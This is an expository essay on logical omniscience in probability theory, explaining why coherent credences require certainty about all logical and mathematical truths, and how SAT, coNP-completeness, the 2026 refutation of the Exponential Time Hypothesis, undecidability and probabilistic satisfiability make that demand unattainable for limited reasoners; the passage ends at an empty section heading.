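# Logical omniscience in probability theory, and why limited reasoners cannot meet it

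## What probability theory asks of beliefs about equivalent statements

Probability theory began as the mathematics of games of chance. Many philosophers, statisticians and economists now also use it as a theory of rational belief, which holds that a person's degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. Under this theory, a rational person must be certain of every logical truth and must believe any two logically equivalent statements to exactly the same degree, even if no one has noticed that they are equivalent. Philosophers call this requirement, which nobody can meet, logical omniscience.

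The statistician Leonard Savage (1967) illustrated this requirement in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* with a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so a person who complied fully with the theory would be certain of the right digit and rule out the other nine. An ordinary person could do this only by computing the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win. Most people would instead give each digit one chance in ten, which seems sensible but violates the theory.

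### Credences, worlds and axioms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and P(A) is the credence in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes credences as distributed over a set of possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case. A possible world is a possibility specific enough to determine whether each statement is true or false. A logical truth, such as "it rains or it does not rain", is true in every logically possible world. One statement entails another if the second is true in every world where the first is true. Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same worlds.

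Stated for sentences, and in much the form that Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives them, the axioms of probability are these:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey the probability axioms are called coherent, and probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent. The best-known argument for probabilism is that an incoherent person would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

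The axioms govern credences at a single time. Bayesians accept them and add a rule for changing credences, called conditionalization. The conditional credence in h given e is P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e), provided that P(e) is above zero. Under conditionalization, a person who learns e, and nothing else, should adopt the old P(h | e) as the new credence in h. To do this, they set their credence to zero in every world where e is false and multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. With a fair die, each face starts at 1/6. Learning that the roll was even lowers 1, 3 and 5 to zero and raises 2, 4 and 6 to 1/3 each, so the credence that the roll was above three goes from 1/2 to 2/3.

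### Deriving the equivalence rule

The equivalence rule, that equivalent statements get equal credence, follows from the three axioms in a few lines, although none of them mentions equivalence. For any statement B, "B or not-B" is a logical truth, so its credence is 1 by the second axiom. B and not-B exclude each other, so by the third axiom that credence is also P(B) + P(not-B). Therefore P(not-B) = 1 − P(B).

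Now let A and B be equivalent and consider the statement "A or not-B". In a world where B is false, the second part is true. In a world where B is true, A is true too, because A and B agree in every world. So "A or not-B" is a logical truth. Its parts also exclude each other, since a world in which both held would make A true and B false. Hence

1 = P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B),

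and therefore P(A) = P(B).

This derivation requires that A and B be equivalent, but it does not require that the person know this or be able to learn it in a lifetime.

A similar argument applies to entailment. If A entails B, then B is equivalent to "A, or B and not-A", and the two cases are mutually exclusive. So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A), and since the last term cannot be negative, P(B) is at least P(A). Probability theory therefore requires a reasoner to be at least as confident of anything a statement entails as of the statement itself, however long the derivation.

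The remaining demand, certainty of every logical truth, is the second axiom. It adds little to the other two demands, because all logical truths are true in every world and are therefore equivalent to one another. Someone who accepted the equivalence rule and gave credence 1 to "it rains or it does not rain" would have to give credence 1 to every other logical truth, including those that take a thousand pages to prove. The entailment rule has the same consequence, since equivalent statements entail each other and neither may then have the lower credence. Given additivity, non-negative credences and certainty of at least one logical truth, each of the three demands implies the other two. A critic who rejects certainty of every logical truth must therefore also reject the equivalence rule or change another part of the theory.

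The rule also applies to learning. If e and e′ are equivalent, then "h and e" is equivalent to "h and e′", so P(h | e) = P(h | e′). A person who conditionalizes must therefore respond in the same way to all logically equivalent wordings of the evidence.

### Sets of outcomes and sentences

Most users of probability never see the equivalence rule stated as a rule, because the standard mathematics assigns probabilities to sets. Kolmogorov's 1933 version, described in Hájek (2011), starts with the set of all outcomes and assigns a number to each subset in a chosen family. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) explains how this relates to ordinary statements. The outcomes can serve as possible worlds, an event is the set of worlds where it occurs, and "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement.

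In the die example, "the roll is neither odd nor below three" and "the roll is a four or a six" are different sentences, and a listener may need a moment to see that they are equivalent. Both pick out the set {4, 6}. The probability function takes that set as its input and returns one number for it, so it cannot give the two sentences different probabilities. The rule that equivalent statements have equal probability therefore holds trivially. But somebody had to work out which set each sentence picks out before assigning any probability.

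Gaifman and Snir instead define probability directly on the sentences of a formal language, so they have to state the equivalence rule explicitly, as the first clause of their definition. They do not offer this as a rival to Kolmogorov's theory, since each sentence can still be matched with the set of worlds in which it is true. But when credences attach to sentences, the rule becomes a requirement that a reasoner can fail to meet. A person can have credence 0.5 in one sentence and 0.4 in another without knowing that the two are equivalent, and finding out may take a great deal of computation.

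### Three strengths of omniscience

The strength of the demand depends on which truths count as logical or, equivalently, on which worlds count as possible.

The weakest version uses truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Here a world is an assignment of true or false to the simple sentences, and a logical truth is a compound sentence that is true on every assignment. Even a competent person can fail to meet this version. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the case of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's law: if (if (if p then q) then p), then p. The student understands every symbol, and the formula is true in all four rows of its table. Until the student has filled in the rows, some doubt seems reasonable, and so does growing confidence as each row turns out true. Under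 the probability axioms, however, the student must have credence 1 in the formula before filling in any of them.

First-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with relations between things. "There is someone whom everyone trusts" entails "everyone trusts someone", but a truth table cannot show this, because in truth-functional logic these are two unrelated simple sentences. According to Gaifman and Snir, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to propose a program for defining probabilities on formal sentences, and he worked with a fragment of language that lacked these quantifiers. Gaifman later brought in full first-order languages. Dogramaci points out that a system allowing only simple steps, such as passing from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", can reach every first-order consequence. A rule that a person must always take the next simple step therefore requires full omniscience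 about first-order logic, even though each step can seem undemanding.

These requirements extend to mathematics through its axioms. A theorem of arithmetic need not be a truth of pure logic, since logic alone does not guarantee that the axioms of arithmetic are true. But any proof uses only finitely many axioms, which can be joined into one statement A. If the proof establishes a theorem T, then T is true in every logically possible world where A is true. "If A, then T" is therefore a first-order logical truth, and it must get credence 1 whether or not anyone has found the proof. By the entailment rule, the credence in T must also be at least as high as the credence in A, so someone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem. The third and strongest version adds only this certainty about the axioms.

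Whether the person betting on π is coherent depends on the version. In truth-functional logic, the ten statements about the digit can count as simple sentences, so a credence of a tenth in each is coherent. In first-order logic, the axioms of arithmetic and a definition of π together entail one of the ten statements. The credence in that statement must then be at least the credence in the axioms, so only a person who gives the axioms a tenth or less can coherently give each digit a tenth. A person who is certain of the axioms must give the right digit 1 and each of the others 0.

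Dogramaci takes further examples from mathematical practice. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, it hardly seems irrational to have been less than certain of it. Some doubt was still reasonable after Andrew Wiles first presented a proof publicly, because that proof contained an error. Another example is the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma, three statements about infinite sets that are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF. Because they do not look alike, a mathematician who had not seen the proofs of equivalence might well have trusted one more than another. But under the axioms of probability, any difference in credence between two of them has to come from worlds in which ZF is false, so a person with credence 0.95 in ZF may let them differ by at most 0.05.

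Gaifman and Snir's own definition goes beyond the third version. In their framework, all worlds share the same natural numbers and differ only in empirical matters, such as how a coin lands. So every true sentence of arithmetic is true in every world and has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent set of axioms that a computer program could list leaves some of these truths unproved, though which ones depends on the axioms.

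In any of the versions that include mathematics, a gap in a person's mathematical knowledge is a form of incoherence, just as a credence of 0.7 in rain together with 0.7 in no rain is. The philosopher Daniel Garber thought this absurd. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), he compared a person who does not know the smallest prime above a million with one who does not know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Neither seems less rational than the other. Yet probabilism allows any credences that sum to 1 over the number of volumes, but only one assignment over the candidates for the prime. The first person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, and the theory does not allow for it.

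### Why coins and urns hide the problem

The assumption caused little trouble in the problems that probability theory was first developed to solve. Hájek traces the theory's origin to games of chance in seventeenth-century France and to the letters between Fermat and Pascal. In such problems, the possible outcomes are given from the start. For example, whoever poses an urn problem specifies that a ball is either white or black before anyone asks for a probability.

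Pettigrew makes the same point about the early uses of Bayesian methods. Suppose someone wants to decide between two hypotheses about a coin's bias by watching twenty tosses. The possible results are easy to list, and anyone who understands the set-up can see how the statements are related. Omniscience then amounts to two requirements that it would be odd to object to. The person must be certain that the first toss landed tails if it did not land heads, and must be at least as confident of heads on the first toss as of heads on both of the first two.

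Suppose someone watches twenty tosses of a coin, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and works out that the sequence is the binary form of 1,000,003. A friend then asks whether the coin has spelled out the smallest prime above a million. The observer may well have a credence somewhere in the middle, and would need to do some arithmetic to improve on it. But if arithmetic counts among the logical truths, conditionalization requires a credence of 1, because 1,000,003 is that prime and the statement is therefore true in every world consistent with the observed tosses.

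## How much computation it takes to tell whether two statements are equivalent

Some equivalences take a few seconds to recognise, and others would take more steps than any computer could carry out. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), a reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished three reasons why a person may not know a logical or mathematical truth. A method for settling the question may exist but require too much computation, as with Savage's remote digit of π. There may be no known method. Or a general method may be impossible. The equivalence rule applies in all three cases.

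### When the method costs too much

In truth-functional logic, a person can always use a truth table to check whether two statements are equivalent. Each row is one way of making the simple sentences true or false, and the person works out the value of each whole formula in every row. Peirce's law, which Pettigrew's student had to assess, contains two simple sentences and so needs four rows.

| p | q | if p then q | if (if p then q) then p | Peirce's law |
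|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The last column is true in every row, so the law is a logical truth. The fourth column matches the first in every row, so "if (if p then q) then p" is equivalent to p, which is easy to miss. Suppose p is "Ann is at home" and q is "the lights are on", with "if" read as the table defines it. The equivalence rule requires the same credence in "Ann is at home" as in "if (if Ann is at home then the lights are on) then Ann is at home".

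Four rows take a minute, but each additional simple sentence doubles the number of rows, so n simple sentences need 2ⁿ rows. Thirty simple sentences need about a billion rows. A computer that checks a billion rows a second finishes in about a second, while a person who checks one row a second needs about 34 years. With 100 simple sentences, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and the same computer needs about 40 trillion years. Even a small school's timetable contains far more than 100 simple sentences when written out as statements of the form "this class has this teacher at this hour".

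Anyone who can solve SAT can test any two truth-functional statements for equivalence. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one row of its truth table. For any statements A and B, let "A and B differ" stand for the formula "(A and not-B) or (B and not-A)", which is true in exactly those rows where one statement is true and the other false. A and B are equivalent when no such row exists, which is exactly when "A and B differ" is unsatisfiable.

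### Why equivalence is hard in the worst case

The truth table is only one method, and a cleverer one might avoid the doubling. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, call a method fast if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the problem, such as the square or cube. Such methods run in polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve.

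NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a row in which the formula is true is such a certificate. Finding that row may take a very long time, but checking it is quick. The problem of deciding whether A and B differ in some row is also in NP, because a row in which they differ is a certificate.

"Are A and B equivalent?" is the opposite question, and only its "no" answers are known to have short certificates. A single row of the truth table where A and B have different truth values proves that they are not equivalent. Proving equivalence requires establishing that no such row exists among all 2ⁿ. Problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates make up the class coNP. Some equivalences have short proofs, but no known proof system provides one for every equivalence. Stephen Cook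 and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a system would make NP and coNP the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Equivalence is also among the hardest problems in coNP. The argument starts from the theorem, proved by Cook in 1971 and independently by Leonid Levin, that SAT is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into a SAT problem with the same answer. Cook described the run of a certificate-checking program using simple sentences such as "memory cell 5 contains a 1 at step 12". He joined these into a formula whose clauses require each step to follow from the one before and the program to accept at the last step. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check. Swapping yes and no answers then shows that every problem in coNP translates into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

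A formula F is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "p and not-p", which is false in every row. So a method for testing equivalence could also test unsatisfiability, and therefore solve every problem in coNP. Equivalence is itself in coNP, so it is coNP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for testing it exists if and only if P = NP.

This measures how hard it is to recognise equivalences, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to obey the equivalence rule. A person who picked one possible world and was certain of everything true in it would give equivalent statements equal credence without testing whether they are equivalent. But that person would have no uncertainty, and computing more sensible credences is harder.

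### Formulas that solvers can settle

A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not come up in practice. Programs called SAT solvers avoid checking most of the truth table. A solver sets one simple sentence to true or false, works out everything that this choice forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It then records the combination of choices that caused the contradiction, which can rule out a huge number of rows at once. After rearranging a circuit to make it smaller or faster, chip designers use SAT solvers to check that the old and new versions are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input.

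According to the summary of *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, better algorithms, machine learning and hardware have brought many problems once thought impossible within reach. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that this progress could continue even if P ≠ NP, since solvers might still work well on the formulas people care about. P might also equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use. A proof either way would therefore not establish how much computation a particular reasoner needs to tell whether two particular statements are equivalent.

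Solvers sometimes need an enormous amount of computation. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, reports one such case. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. This becomes a SAT problem with one simple sentence for each number, "this number is red", and two clauses for each triple, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. Such a colouring exists for n = 7,824, and a computer can check it in moments, but none exists for n = 7,825. A truth table showing that none exists would have about 10²³⁵⁵ rows. The solver needed about two days on 800 processor cores, and its proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

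A proof that a formula can be satisfied can be much shorter than a proof that a similar formula cannot. A list of colours proves that the formula for 7,824 can be satisfied, but the only proof then available that the formula for 7,825 cannot be satisfied was too long for any person to read. Both formulas are purely truth-functional, so even the weakest version of logical omniscience requires a credence of exactly 0 in the formula for 7,825.

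### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

If P ≠ NP, no method for SAT runs in polynomial time, but methods much faster than 2ⁿ could still exist. For a long time many researchers worked with a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins at most three simple sentences (called variables) or their negations by "or". As Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables.

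The known algorithms fitted the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 by Monien and Speckenmeyer, whose running time grows as φⁿ, where n is the number of variables and φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, this cuts the truth table's 40 trillion years to roughly 25,000 years, ignoring the smaller factor for the formula's length, but each added variable still multiplies the time by φ.

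The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic then released its own, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal model had found ten days before. Both come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The algorithms also solve a harder problem than the hypothesis was about, since they count the satisfying rows instead of merely deciding whether there are any. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new running time is

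2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where the O allows for a constant multiplier that the formula leaves unspecified. The exponent is n divided by √(log n) / log log n, and that divisor grows without limit. Whatever constant c someone proposes, the exponent therefore falls below cn once n is large enough, which is what refutes the hypothesis.

However, the divisor grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.6 for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The hidden constant can cancel savings of that size. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates that with a constant of only 3, OpenAI's bound would start to beat the full truth table at about 10¹²⁶ variables.

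The actual algorithms are much further from use than that. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameter choices in OpenAI's paper to compute the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is about 2 to the power of ten billion variables. No computer could store a formula of either size, so the algorithm tries all the rows on every formula that anyone could write down.

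Better engineering is unlikely to make Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm usable. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated how many variables a problem needs before the algorithm beats the best earlier methods, which is a harder test than beating the truth table. Tightening each part of the construction lowered the estimate for general 3-SAT from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). Majdoddin then proved, in a model that counts only the main part of the computation, that no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions of this kind can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable algorithm would need a different idea.

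There is a further obstacle for someone who wants to compare two ordinary statements. "A and B differ" is rarely in the form that 3-SAT requires, so it has to be rewritten, and rewriting adds variables. Peirce's law is a small example. It has three "if"s, and the standard rewriting gives each of them a new variable:

- x stands for "if p then q",
- y stands for "if x then p",
- z stands for "if y then p", which is the whole law.

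Short clauses then tie each new variable to its meaning. The clauses for x are "not-x or not-p or q", "x or p" and "x or not-q". Adding the clause "not-z" tests whether the law can be false. It cannot, so the complete list of clauses, which has five variables instead of the original two, is unsatisfiable.

In general, the number of variables after rewriting grows with the length of the formula. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new bound for lists of clauses of any width therefore becomes 2^(O(L/√(log L))), where L is the length of the formula. This is worse than the truth table if a formula is long but has few simple sentences. With 30 simple sentences and a million connectives, the truth table has about a billion rows that each take about a million steps, so a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in under two weeks. The rewritten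 formula has more than a million variables, and the new bound is useless because its exponent is in the hundreds of thousands. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve SAT for clauses of unlimited width in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, up to a polynomial factor, for some fixed ε above zero.

Fortnow points out that the new algorithms also don't speed up the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities, because expressing that problem as 3-SAT takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several network problems in which the solution has to be connected. A natural way to write these problems as formulas uses about n log n variables for a network of n points, and the extra factor of log n adds more running time than the new bound saves.

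Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older and weaker conjecture, Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It states that no algorithm solves SAT for lists of clauses of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they divide the exponent by something like √(log L), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of L. If the hypothesis is true, the number of steps needed to test equivalence in the worst case is still very nearly exponential in the length of the statements.

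### When no method is known

In all the cases so far, a person can at least work out in advance how much computation is needed. The truth table for 100 simple sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and computing the billionth digit of π takes a predictable number of steps. In Hacking's second case, however, nobody has a procedure that is known to end with an answer. One can search through possible proofs, shortest first, until a proof of the statement or of its negation turns up. But nobody knows whether such a proof exists or how long it would be, so nobody can say whether or when the search will stop.

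For much of the twentieth century, a stock example of an unsettled mathematical question was whether the digits 0123456789 occur in a row in the decimal expansion of π. Anyone could compute more digits and look, but failing to find the sequence, however many digits they checked, would not have shown that it never occurs. In 1997 a computation led by Yasumasa Kanada found it, some 17 billion digits in. A finite amount of computation was always enough to settle the question, but no one could have said beforehand how much.

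P versus NP is a current example. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote about it, and experts disagree about how long the search for a proof will take. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in late November that a proof "is not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

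The same question illustrates logical uncertainty among specialists. Croucher reports in *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell.’* that 88 per cent of respondents to a 2019 poll expected the answer to be P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his credence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It rose to 96 per cent on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain algebraic expressions.

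Gaifman and Snir's framework allows none of Aaronson's three figures, even though they look like careful responses to evidence. P ≠ NP can be written as a statement about whole numbers, and the framework gives every such statement probability 1 or 0. The version of omniscience that requires certainty of the axioms and of what follows from them allows the figures only if the axioms neither prove nor refute P ≠ NP.

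One example from the older hypotheses is specifically about equivalence. After October 2026 several researchers suggested replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Weak ETH, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of variables. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is instead stated in terms of the length of the formula and allows clauses of any width. Brunner and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent. The main difficulty is that a formula with few variables can have a great many clauses, so they split such a formula into a large collection of formulas with fewer clauses. Before seeing the proof, a complexity theorist might well have trusted one hypothesis slightly more than the other, but the equivalence rule forbids this for anyone certain of the axioms of mathematics.

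Statements can leave this category when someone finds a proof, as has happened with two famous ones whose proofs are now written out in full detail. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but a proof written for mathematicians skips steps that trained readers can fill in. A Lean proof has to include enough detail for a computer to check every step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* puts the length of Anthropic's Lean version at 13 million lines. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was first proved on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without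 a break would take about 200 days.

These numbers measure what it took to write down the proofs that people had. The theorems may need much less, because the first proof of a statement can be far longer than the shortest. The numbers also don't include the work of finding a proof. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, while a coherent person certain of the axioms would have had credence 1 in the hypothesis throughout.

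Having a machine check a proof saves most of the reading but does not bring complete certainty. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a fault in how Lean handled very long positions in a piece of text, and used it to write a few lines that Lean marked as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core checker was not at fault. The false proof relied on an option that also trusts Lean's compiler, and that option appears when anyone asks Lean to list the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. A reasonable person who sees a machine's verdict may still doubt the machine slightly, and therefore the theorem. But if the theorem follows from axioms that person is certain of, coherence requires them to be certain of the theorem too.

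### When no method can exist

Truth tables do not work for first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". A world in this logic is a collection of things and the relations between them, and there are infinitely many such worlds, some containing infinitely many things. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would determine whether any given first-order statement is a logical truth. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists.

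Turing's proof came from a question about computer programs. A modern version starts from the assumption that a program H can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. If it does, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops. Run on its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

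The remaining step connects programs to logic, much as Cook's theorem did 35 years later. For each program and input, one can write a first-order statement of the form "if the computation begins like this and every step follows these rules, then it stops at some step". Because first-order logic has "every" and "some", one finite statement can describe a computation of any length. The statement is a logical truth exactly when the program stops. A method for recognising logical truths would therefore provide the program H, so no such method can exist.

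The result also applies to equivalence. A statement is a logical truth exactly when it is equivalent to "everything is identical to itself", so a method for testing equivalence would also test for logical truth. Faster computers and longer lives would not help, because the theorem covers every step-by-step procedure, however many steps it takes.

The impossibility applies only to confirming that two statements are not equivalent. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1930 that every first-order logical truth has a finite proof in a standard system of rules. A computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If A and B are equivalent, this search will eventually find a proof of "A if and only if B". If they are not equivalent, the search will never find one, but the person cannot tell this from any number of failures, because they can't rule out a longer proof that the computer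 has yet to check.

Running a second search alongside the first, for a world where A and B differ, does not always settle the question. A computer can check the worlds with one thing in them, then those with two, and so on. This finds a difference if A and B differ in some finite world, but some statements differ only in infinite worlds. Suppose A is the statement "everyone has someone taller than them, no one is taller than themselves, and if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third", and B is a contradiction. A is false in every finite world, because somebody in a finite group has to be the tallest. But A is true in some infinite worlds, so it is not equivalent to B. The search for a proof that A and B are equivalent never succeeds, and the search through finite worlds never finds a difference.

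People can settle this case by thinking about an endless sequence of ever taller people. Church and Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that can tell whether the statements in any pair are equivalent, which is what someone would need to recognise all first-order equivalences. It does not identify a particular pair that is beyond human understanding.

Some parts of first-order logic do have a method for testing equivalence. If statements use only properties of single things, such as "is tall" or "is red", and no relations between things, it is enough to check worlds of limited size. With k properties there are only 2ᵏ kinds of thing, so a statement that is true in some world is true in one with at most 2ᵏ things. Ten properties already allow 1,024 kinds, so this fragment belongs to Hacking's first case, in which a method exists but can take too much computation. Adding one relation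 between two things, such as "trusts" or "is taller than", makes the general problem unsolvable.

The theorem also implies that no formula can calculate, from the length of a logical truth, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If there were one, a computer could check every possible proof of a statement up to that limit and, if none worked, conclude that the statement was not a logical truth. The theorem rules out such a method. Any such formula therefore sets the limit too low for some logical truths, even if it gives 2ⁿ for a statement of length n, or a tower of exponents n levels high. Some logical truths need proofs far longer than the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem or the 200 terabytes for the colouring problem.

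Even the one-sided method fails for the truths of arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, anyone who follows a fixed procedure for finding proofs and never accepts a falsehood will miss some of the truths that Gaifman and Snir's framework requires them to be certain of, even if the procedure runs forever.

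## Why coherent probabilities are hard, and sometimes impossible, to compute

A person who could recognise every equivalence would still have to calculate which credences to have. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane illustrate this with a bet on a point picked at random in a circle, with equal areas equally likely. The bet pays $1 if the point lands in a square whose corners touch the circle. If the circle has radius 1, its area is π and the square's area is 2, so the probability of winning is 2/π.

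Suppose the bet costs $0.63662. A coherent person who is certain of the mathematics has a credence of exactly 2/π in winning, and can tell at once whether the price is too high. Someone who knows only that π starts 3.14159 can calculate that 2/π lies between about 0.636618 and 0.636621, but the price falls inside that range, so they can't tell whether it is too high. With one more digit, they would know that π is at least 3.141592, so 2/π is just below 0.63662 and the bet loses a tiny amount on average.

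In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild calls a real number computable if a program can produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it for any n. A credence of 2/π is computable in this sense. Because 2/π is irrational, it never equals a price with finitely many decimals, and computing enough digits will always show whether it is above or below that price. Other coherent credences take far more computation, and no program can assign coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic.

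### Checking whether a list of probabilities is coherent

Suppose a person has credence 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". The worlds where both are true have a total weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the worlds where only A is true and 0.4 for those where only B is. "A or B" would then have probability 1.1, and the worlds where neither is true would have a weight of −0.1. The three credences are therefore incoherent, even though any two of them are coherent together.

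A bookmaker could exploit this person by selling them a $1 bet on A for $0.70 and a $1 bet on B for $0.60, and buying a $1 bet on "A and B" from them for $0.20. The person pays $1.10 overall. They get back $1 if at least one of the statements is true and nothing otherwise, so they lose at least $0.10. A set of bets like this, which loses money in every possible case, is called a Dutch book.

The general problem of checking such a list is called probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. The input is a list of truth-functional statements with a probability for each. The list is coherent if each row of the truth table can be given a nonnegative weight so that all the weights add up to 1 and the weights of the rows where each statement is true add up to its stated probability. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), George Boole first posed the problem in 1854 and several people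 later rediscovered it. Bruno de Finetti proved that a list is coherent in this sense exactly when it allows no Dutch book.

One of Finger's examples is a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene is present in 60 per cent of patients. If the doctor is right, patients have at least two of the genes on average. But three genes at 60 per cent each give an average of 1.8, so the hypothesis and the data cannot both be correct. Comparing averages shows this without having to work out a weight for each of the eight possible gene combinations. With 100 simple sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ unknown weights, and there is usually no such shortcut.

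Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, showed that PSAT is nevertheless in NP. A list of k probabilities gives k equations for the weights, and one more equation makes the weights sum to 1. By a standard result about linear equations, if these equations have a solution with no negative weights, they have one with at most k + 1 positive weights. So for 50 statements about 100 simple sentences, if the list is coherent, 51 rows and their weights are enough to prove it, and a computer can check them quickly.

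Finding those rows is the hard part. SAT is the special case of PSAT in which every stated probability is 1, so PSAT is NP-complete, and a fast method for it exists if and only if P = NP. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved that PSAT stays NP-complete when each statement contains at most two simple sentences or their negations joined by "or", a restriction that makes SAT easy.

Their proof uses the problem of colouring a map red, green or blue so that neighbouring regions differ, which is NP-complete for networks in general. For each region, the list gives probability 1/3 to each of "this region is red", "this region is green" and "this region is blue". It gives probability 1 to the statements that no region has two colours and that no two neighbours share one. Since the colours exclude each other and their probabilities sum to 1, every row with positive weight gives each region exactly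 one colour, and so describes a correct colouring. Conversely, rotating the three colours in a correct colouring produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings a weight of 1/3 yields the probabilities in the list. The list is therefore coherent exactly when the map can be coloured. The probabilities of 1/3 are needed because leaving every region uncoloured would satisfy all the other statements.

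An incoherent list of probabilities has a Dutch book against it, and the stakes are short enough to write down. But confirming that the bets lose in every case may require checking all 2ⁿ rows of the truth table. Equivalence has a similar asymmetry between "yes" and "no" answers, except that here the answer with a short certificate is "yes, the list is coherent".

### Bayesian inference as weighted counting

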